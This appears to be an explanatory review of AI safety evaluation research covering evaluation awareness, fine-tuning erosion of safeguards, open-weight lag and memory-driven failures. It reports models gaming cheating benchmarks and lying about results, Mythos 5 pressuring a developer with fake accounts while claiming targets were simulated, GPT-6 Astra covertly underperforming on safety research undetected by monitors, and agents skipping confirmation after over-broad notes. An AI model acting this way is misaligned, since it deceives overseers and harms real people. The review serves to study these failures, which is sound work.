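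Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a thought about being tested into the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the results, which conflict. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff used this method and also compared the models' own unaltered replies. They found that stated awareness had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that stated awareness raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, a set of safety test prompts.

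The same review describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored better on those tests but never mentioned that they were being tested. This should concern anyone who relies on models to say when they recognise a test.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt a model into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

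This experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, which peralice picked because it had been the most revealing in an earlier experiment, so the effect may well be smaller elsewhere. But other evidence also suggested that Fable 5.2's good conduct was narrower than it looked. It almost never cheated on most of peralice's tempting tasks, and its cheating rate averaged about 10% over the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But in some of the runs counted as cheating, it had lied about the numbers in its own code, and it exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming test. Peralice concluded that it lies and overclaims about as often as Opus 5.5.

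### What the model thinks the test is for

Suspicion of being tested may be too broad a category. A model that thinks a prompt tests its ability has a reason to comply with a dangerous request, while one that thinks the prompt tests its safety has a reason to refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) separated these two kinds of awareness in Qwen3-32B using the FORTRESS prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety.

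To test whether the interpretation caused the difference, the researchers took replies that showed no awareness of a test and inserted one of eleven thoughts about one. Ten of the eleven shifted compliance in the predicted direction. If each had been equally likely to shift it either way, ten or more would have matched the prediction about 0.6% of the time. An effect of interpretation could partly explain why earlier experiments conflict. Steering might remove 80% of a model's mentions of tests but leave most of its mentions of *safety* tests, in which case its behaviour might hardly change.

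OpenAI found something similar in agents. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Surprisingly, all six models handled these situations safely less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often said the test was measuring something it wasn't.

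Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Agents did substantially better when told the test's true objective and substantially worse when told a false one. This is plausible, since an agent that finds a locked folder may well try to get past the lock if it believes the test measures whether it can finish the job.

The comparison with real use is less solid than this intervention, because matching a test to a real decision requires judgement, and the test may be harder. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that evaluation awareness always makes a model look better. It may also explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. Peralice's line revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which is close to naming the true objective.

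### Suspicion as an excuse

A model that suspects a test can do real damage if it is wrong. During an AISI hacking challenge, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

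In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore looks at least partly like a rationalisation. The investigators found similar problems in other companies' models.

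They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that attacks people after convincing itself they are fake could do the same in real use. Good conduct is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaves well.

Newer models behaved better in this situation, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement would be a safety gain, and might last, if it came from better training, but not if the models only got better at recognising the test.

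### GPT-6 Astra and the purpose of the work

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a case that resembles evaluation awareness but has a different cause. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. According to OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

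Both halves of the comparison were tests with matched tasks but different stated purposes, so being tested can't by itself explain the difference in results. The safety description could also have made the model more suspicious that it was being tested, but OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, the model did poor work and let people think it was trying.

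A tester has to give the model the same task with different stated purposes and compare the results. With only the safety version, a 10% score would have looked like the limit of the model's ability. Making the test more realistic wouldn't solve this, since the model would presumably also do worse in real safety research. OpenAI found that the gap between versions grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause.

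### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can try to remove the clues that give a test away. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys three approaches: making the test more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing awareness inside the model. Suppression is open to the objection about refusal, and it also produces a model slightly different from the one people will use.

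The experiments on open-weight models in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggest that models respond more to whether the task is plausible than to how realistic the scenario is. A tester could add a hundred convincing emails to a fake office and still reveal the test by asking for something nobody would ask an assistant to do. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its situation eliminated awareness of the test, even in capable models. But if the real product includes such instructions, removing them makes the test less like the product.

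A test can give an inaccurate result even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security infrastructure in a test and fully believes that the job is real. If the company later uses the model in a different security role, the test may be a poor guide to how it behaves there.

### Replaying real traffic

A developer can test a new model before release by replaying past conversations instead of inventing scenarios. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, reports that models classified these replays as tests about as often as they did real conversations, which was not true of traditional tests. OpenAI also used the replays to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release.

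The best check on such predictions is a kind of misconduct whose real rate changed by at least half. In these categories, the replay gave a more accurate estimate than the previous rates in 8 of 11 comparisons, and a more accurate one than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. The result against previous rates is encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that was no better than them would do at least this well about 11% of the time.

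The user's messages don't respond to the new model, as in Moore and colleagues' replay of delusional conversations. A modest sample is also unlikely to include very rare harms, even if the messages are authentic.

Outside evaluators mostly can't do this, because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public collections of chats could be used instead. But people who let researchers publish their chats may use chatbots differently from other people, and are probably less likely to be planning a crime.

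### Watching models in use

The remaining option is to measure misconduct in actual use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for faked results, false claims and similar behaviour in the natural use of coding agents, so there is no need to convince the model that a test is real. Developers can also use what they find to build better tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and built tests from its failures. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in actual use, which is stronger evidence of a lasting gain than a better test score alone.

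Measuring a model's safety in use comes too late to protect the first people it harms, and it depends on detecting the harm. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

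One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

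Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that behaves well only where it believes it is being monitored. It might conclude from a customer's strict privacy settings that nobody is keeping records, and misbehave there. They also see a risk in turning every failure that monitors catch into a test and then training on it. Failures that monitors miss never become tests, so training could gradually favour them.

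## Do safeguards last when models are modified or less guarded rivals catch up?

A safety score describes the version of a model that the tester ran. Further training changes the weights, and the old score then belongs to a model that may no longer be in use. Developers retrain their own models often, and their customers fine-tune them too. A bank might fine-tune a model on its past letters so that it writes in the house style, and anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. (A system that kept learning during use would never stay the version that somebody tested.)

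A safety gain can also lose much of its value even if the model doesn't change. If another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, people who want to do harm can use that one instead.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The bank doesn't want a less safe model, and its letters contain nothing dangerous. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that this kind of ordinary fine-tuning weakened safety in every case they tried.

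The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two popular collections of general questions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. Each model went through 14,624 question-and-answer pairs up to five times. The researchers then sent the models 440 unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and measured the share they fulfilled. All four combinations of model and data fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the original models. Further passes through the data left the rate at its new level or raised it again.

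The researchers also trained every combination five times with different *random seeds*, which set the chance elements of training. After four passes through one of the collections, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. If a developer tested a new protective measure on a single training run and saw the rate fall from 82% to 73%, the drop could have come from the seed alone.

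Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before. Making word choice more random raised Llama's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning makes a model more harmful or slightly less harmful, and with this much variation, single runs could easily produce conflicting results.

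To find out what causes the damage, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did much less harm, and with one collection it even made the model slightly safer at first. So the main cause seems to be the new content or format of the answers, not the mechanics of fine-tuning. A simple explanation that fits this result is that training adjusts the weights to make the new answers more likely, and nothing in a set of harmless questions rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful ones.

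The same explanation covers a case where harmless data improved a model. In Dubiński's experiments, training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless chats removed nearly all of the misconduct caused by earlier training on insecure code. Later training can apparently erode the effects of earlier training, whether good or bad.

These were small models, and leading models may hold up better. The benchmark also counts a request as fulfilled even if the reply does little harm, as when one fine-tuned Llama model answered a request for hate speech with something essentially harmless. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a model needs to test the result, preferably across more than one training run.

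### Safeguards built to survive modification

Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that keep working after someone fine-tunes the model. Such safeguards would matter most for open-weight models, because developers lose control of those models on release. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025) warns against relying on the current methods. Its case studies show that these safeguards are extremely difficult to test, and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are.

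The variation that Fraser and colleagues measured suggests one reason safeguards may not last when a model is modified. Someone who modifies a model can choose the data, the settings and the number of attempts. The defender can test only some of those choices, and a defence that withstands those may still fail against others.

The paper recommends narrower claims about precisely defined attackers. Calling a safeguard "tamper-resistant" is close to meaningless, but other researchers can check a claim that it survived a stated amount of further training by someone with a stated budget. FAR.AI's estimate that its attacks had not broken two leading models below $14,000 is a similar claim.

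### Teaching values earlier in training

Another approach is to give a model its values before training it on conversations, in the hope that they will shape everything it learns afterwards. *Alignment midtraining* does this by extending the initial text-prediction training with many documents about the behaviour the developer wants.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher might follow a charter, which sets rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or it might simply pick the cheapest crew. The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters:

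1. One copy of the model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.
2. Both copies then learned to follow instructions in the usual way.
3. Both learned the dispatching task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. The examples therefore gave no hint about which motive was the right one.
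4. The researchers tested both copies on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

Midtraining worked well under these conditions. The charter copy followed the charter in 90% of the test cases, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The researchers then repeated step 3 but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter copy followed the charter in 13% of cases, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

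This is less alarming than it sounds, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well. The 164 were the only examples in that stage that distinguished between the motives, and all of them supported the same one. Even so, they outweighed a huge number of midtraining documents. In a further test with equal numbers of examples for each motive, both copies' original motives still weakened. This kind of conflict is realistic, since real training data are bound to contain some examples that go against the developer's intentions.

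The 164 examples changed only how the charter copy assigned crews. Its knowledge of the charter was as good as before, and it was about as likely to claim that it preferred following rules to making a profit. An evaluator who only talked to it would have missed the change. Agents that behave well in chat but badly when carrying out tasks show the same gap between conversation and action.

Baines and colleagues found other weaknesses:

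- Rules that appeared only in the midtraining documents carried over unevenly. When the later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. Removing worked examples of those two rules from the documents reduced the benefit.
- The type of later training mattered. In another Gemma model, the benefit of midtraining nearly disappeared when reinforcement learning replaced training on examples. When that model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoted it word for word, and chose the cheaper crew anyway.

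Baines and colleagues review other studies of the method, which disagree. Anthropic's researchers found that documents about the company's principles for Claude improved behaviour in agent tests that the training had not covered, and this improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers found that the effects tended to disappear when a model learned to reason, and saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

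The dispatching world is simple, most of its results come from a single training run per condition, and the leading companies may have better versions of the method. Midtraining seems to help when later training agrees with it, but seems unreliable for correcting later training that doesn't.

### When rivals have the same abilities

Even if one company's safeguards never weakened, other companies' models might still do what its model refuses to do. Gleave, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argued that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because people who intend harm will gravitate to the most vulnerable one. For example, Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request to promote clearly harmful acts, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed to almost none, so someone willing to try all three would probably still have found a model that agreed.

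How much a gain at one company reduces the total risk depends on how many people would look for another model. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse AI for the same purpose. A popular chatbot's safeguards used to fail 20% of the time, and after an improvement they fail 1% of the time. An equally capable model with weak safeguards helps 90% of the time. Some people seek out the weaker model, and the rest use the popular chatbot:

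| Share who seek out the weaker model | Successes before the improvement | Successes after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 10% | 270 | 99 | 63% |
| 30% | 410 | 277 | 32% |
| 100% | 900 | 900 | 0% |

The chatbot's own score improves by 95% in every row of the table. Impulsive people probably belong near the top and organised groups near the bottom, so the argument about the least-guarded model is strongest for planned, high-stakes misuse.

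In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

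Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their description of GLM-5.3 as lacking "meaningful safeguards" leaves out the safeguards Z.ai tried. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Reporters Baptista and Chen add that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor its work. But critics told them such protections are harder to enforce once people can download the model. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer has no reason to install Z.ai's monitoring.

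The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, had more mixed findings on the previous version, GLM-5.2. The model would help an agent develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. Even the least guarded developers can make safety gains, and under Gleave's argument those gains reduce misuse most.

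### How far behind open-weight models are

As long as only one company's model has a dangerous ability, the risk from that ability depends entirely on that company's safeguards. The time until others catch up therefore matters, and several groups have tried to measure it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models, as of December 3, 2026. Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to match the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days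 behind.

The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates since 2025. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which favours open source, compares the length of tasks models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking in particular, as does Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

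| Source | Date (2026) | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests of different models, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. But Epoch AI's general estimate was 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. It's safest to assume a lag of roughly 3 to 6 months, with no clear trend.

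These comparisons only use models that developers had announced or released. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag behind the best closed systems is probably longer. Matching a score also doesn't mean matching every ability. If Barry counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, he is placing the model level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In that case, GLM-5.3 may have the same kind of hacking ability as Mythos Preview, but at a lower level.

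Running the best open-weight models still requires specialised hardware, but that barrier is temporary too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year.

### What defenders can do with the time

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview shows how a lag can be useful. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone with weak safeguards, attackers and defenders would have started looking for vulnerabilities at the same time.

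Finding a software flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in a web browser after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A lag of four to seven months is ample for a company that updates its browser every few weeks, but very short for a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years.

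Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company like Hugging Face has the staff to use such a model and most hospitals don't.

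AISI's tests may also overstate the immediate danger. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a 32-step attack on one of them. But safeguards did little to slow the open-weight models, which were cheaper to run than the closed models they matched.

A lag before less guarded rivals catch up is more valuable if defenders can use it to fix vulnerabilities. Gleave thinks defenders should respond to AI hacking by finding and fixing software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. For chemical and biological weapons, he would put more weight on the models' safeguards, because human vulnerabilities are much harder to fix than software flaws. Six months might be enough to fix thousands of bugs, but it isn't enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against every plausible pathogen.

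Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but sees no practical way to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI now that capable open-weight models are available. He would focus on limiting the harm from misuse, for example by securing software and restricting the materials needed for weapons. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, though safeguards on models still reduce the number of attackers to stop.

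### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so anything that weakens the refusals makes that knowledge available again. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, like a bank's letters, might still make the model more willing to discuss pathogens, but it couldn't supply details the model never learned, because someone would have to find that material and train the model on it.

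In late 2025, Gleave called this filtering a promising direction for open-weight models but said that safeguards against tampering still needed significant progress. This was his opinion, and he did not present test results. There is good reason to expect that filtering will outlast refusals, and that it will work better for some subjects than for others. A few specialised laboratory methods make up little of a model's training text, and most users would never miss them. Knowledge of software flaws is much harder to separate out, because programmers need it to write secure code.

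An agent that can search the web might find what the developer removed from the training data, and a user can paste a document containing it into the conversation. The ICLR paper's advice therefore applies to filtering too, so a claim that filtering is durable should specify what the attacker can add. The least-guarded-model argument also applies, because one company's filtering doesn't change a rival's training data.

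### People who aren't looking for a weaker model

The least-guarded-model argument assumes that someone other than the user is at risk and that the user wants the safeguards to fail. Neither is true of someone in a mental health crisis. If ChatGPT stops reinforcing its users' delusions, those users are safer even if other chatbots still do it, because they did not choose ChatGPT for its weak safeguards.

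Accidents with agents work much the same way. When Claude sent a false murder tip to the police, it made no difference how other companies' models would have behaved. A company that makes its agents more careful prevents the accidents those agents would have caused, and that benefit lasts after its rivals catch up.

Rivals can still matter indirectly, because some people leave a chatbot that refuses too often, and a lonely user might prefer a companion that agrees with everything. But for these harms, the size of the benefit depends mainly on how many people use the safer product. Fine-tuning is the more direct threat. If a company builds a counselling service on a modified copy of a well-tested model, its users get only the safeguards that remain after the modification.

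## Why might safeguards fail when capabilities combine in one system?

Giving a chatbot a new ability can weaken its safeguards, even if the model isn't retrained. Suppose a counselling service lets its chatbot remember each client from week to week. Every safety test began with a chatbot that remembered nothing, so the results may not apply to one with six months of notes on a client.

*Capability convergence* means that abilities once found in separate systems come together in one. The argument that this endangers safeguards has three steps:

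1. Each safeguard relies on some assumption about the system. A filter that checks replies, for example, relies on harm being visible in the reply.
2. A new capability can remove that assumption. Once a chatbot can transfer money, it can do harm and reply only "Done".
3. A combination of capabilities can remove several assumptions at once, so the safeguards that should have caught the first failure may fail too.

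Hardly anyone would dispute the first step. The evidence for the second differs from one capability to another:

| New capability | Assumption it can remove | Safeguard affected | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory across sessions | Each conversation starts fresh | Requests for confirmation, content filters | Experiments |
| Learning during use | The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Evaluation before release | Argument for changing weights, experiments for stored experience |
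| Personalisation and voice | Users judge advice independently | The user's judgement, human approval | Experiments for personalisation, argument for voice |
| Tools and autonomy | A person reads the output before anything happens | Reply filters, later monitoring | Experiments and real incidents |
| Joint handling of text and images | Refusals learned in text cover everything the model produces | Safety training, filters | Experiments, with an uncertain cause |

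Most of these experiments add a single capability, so there is less direct evidence for the third step.

### Memory across sessions

If a user persuades a chatbot without memory to drop a precaution, the precaution returns in the next conversation. Many products no longer reset this way. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all added some form of lasting memory between February 2024 and August 2025 (Ireri, *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, 2025).

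Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether harmless sessions could make later ones dangerous:

1. An agent carried out a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking.
2. The agent wrote itself a note about the session.
3. In a new session, with the note loaded, the agent received a high-stakes task. A check or a question to the user would have revealed a problem.

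Without a note, the agents went ahead without checking in fewer than 1% of runs. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one simulated case, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account it had not verified. A filter for malicious content would have found nothing, because every earlier session was harmless and the agent had written the note itself.

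Safeguards can fail partly because agents write down broader rules than their users gave them. An agent told "No need to check with me" during a clean-up can record it as a standing order never to ask. The researchers rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Agents also apply accurate records too widely. When they received the raw transcript instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. Reading the notes wouldn't reliably reveal the dangerous ones, because a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

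This is also the best experimental evidence for the third step of the argument. The agent needed memory to keep the permission after the chore ended, and tools to send the payment. The experiment probably exaggerates the everyday risk, though, because Liang and colleagues chose tasks to which the permission did not apply and loaded the memory automatically. A real product might retrieve only memories that seem relevant.

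Other harmless memories distorted the agents' judgement. After users complained about feedback that had missed errors, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes that agents wrote after correctly updating some outdated software tests led Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat in 74% of runs on an impossible programming benchmark, up from 29%. The same kind of note barely affected Claude Fable 5.

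Memory can also become riskier as it grows. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient and, months later, copies details from those notes into a reply to another.

When researchers ran an email agent through an Enron employee's mailbox, violations piled up over time, but they also did for an agent with no memory. The company was approaching collapse, and its emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze it at several points and gave each frozen copy the same harmless requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from what it had stored. The rate still rose as memory accumulated. This measure leaves out cases where memory made a reply safer, and the researchers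 chose some requests because they were likely to cause violations, so it doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use. But the result shows that a test with an empty or nearly empty memory can miss violations that appear as memory accumulates.

### Learning during use

Removing something a model has learned into its weights is much harder than deleting a bad note. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Learning during use would end that sequence, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

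The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them security professionals with good reasons. The assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people. After six months, it refuses much less than it did in the original tests, although nobody has attacked it. Constantly repeating the tests would not fully solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests.

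This argument is theoretical, and in January 2026 the Initiative thought such learning was still some way off for leading models. But the argument is plausible, because fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers was enough to weaken refusals in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers have tested a milder form of learning, in which an agent stores its experience but its weights don't change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent built on a large Qwen model. After the agent accumulated memories of earlier work, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless experience. Giving the agents records of past refusals made them safer, but they then refused too many legitimate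 requests.

### Personalisation and voice

A user's scepticism is a safeguard too, because a sceptical user may ignore a chatbot's bad advice. Personalisation could weaken this safeguard by helping the chatbot find the argument most likely to persuade that particular user.

Ireri describes three experiments on personalised persuasion. In the first, researchers from the University of Zurich had a model infer Reddit users' age, politics and other attributes from their posts. Messages tailored to these profiles were up to six times as persuasive as messages written by people. This comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the tailored messages were also written by an AI. After an outcry from users who had not known they were subjects, the researchers never published the study. The second experiment, a randomised trial, is better evidence. People debating a model were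 significantly more likely to come to agree with it when it had access to their personal information. In the third, ChatGPT's personalised messages were more influential than its other messages.

All three experiments used far less information than a chatbot might gather over years of private conversation. Ireri expects more information to mean more influence, which is plausible but goes beyond the experiments. A voice might add to the effect by making a chatbot seem more like a friend, but the experiments did not test this because they used written messages.

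Chatbots with memory bring up private matters uninvited. In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,400 harmless requests along with a history that contained something sensitive. When one user asked for a quiet Saturday plan that would help her "feel like myself again", the reply drew on her earlier conversations about gender transition. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for unrequested use of the history. Average scores were close to zero without memory. With memory, GPT-5.4 mini averaged between 9 and 27, depending on the memory system, and the other three models between 51 and 83. A high score doesn't always mean harm, because some people would welcome such replies. Adding one sentence asking for restraint also had a strong effect.

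Personalisation also makes testing harder. Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, argues that it invalidates "core assumptions about how to run tests", because the risk comes from the model combined with the information it has accumulated about a person. A tester with a new account doesn't see how the chatbot behaves with long-standing users.

### Tools and autonomy

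Filters and monitoring suit a chatbot that does harm through text. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) argues that filtering replies is no longer enough once an agent can overwrite files or leak private data. The incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents support this, since some of the damage came from steps that looked like routine work.

The usual replacement is to have a person approve important actions, but other capabilities can weaken this safeguard. The agent's memory may contain a note that the user doesn't want to be asked, a danger that Liang and colleagues demonstrated in experiments. An agent that knows its user well may also describe a risky action in the way most likely to win consent, though this is a conjecture based on the persuasion research.

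*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more generally that an agent that obeys its rules under one kind of oversight may not obey them when its tools, incentives or monitoring change. It is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens.

### Text and images together

Some models that once handled only text can now also read and create images. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called Uni-SafeBench to test whether the safety a model learned in text survives this change. It contains 2,939 harmful requests in seven kinds of task.

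The most useful comparison involves five models that share a starting point, the text model Qwen2.5-7B. These are their rates of safe replies to harmful requests written entirely in text:

| Model | What it handles | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text only | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text, and reads images | 98.7% |
| Show-o2 | Text, reads and creates images | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Text, reads and creates images | 66.0% |
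| Bagel | Text, reads and creates images | 51.4% |

The requests contained no images, so difficulty understanding images can't explain the losses. Peng and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with words typical of a refusal. The probability was about 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Tar-7B, and close to zero for Bagel.

The table isn't enough to tell whether the damage comes from combining the abilities or from the extra training, but it gives some reason to suspect the training. Qwen2.5-VL gained the ability to read images without becoming less safe, and Show-o2 lost much less safety than Bagel. Fine-tuning can also erode refusals even when it adds no new ability. If so, a developer might prevent much of the loss by repeating the safety training afterwards.

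Closed models that combine several abilities also scored much higher on safety than open ones. Across all seven tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 gave safe responses 87.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the open model Tar-7B and 53.1% for Bagel, which is also open. GPT-4o reached 94.6% on the five tasks that researchers could test it on. These scores don't show whether combining abilities made the closed models less safe, because nobody outside the companies can compare them with earlier text-only versions.

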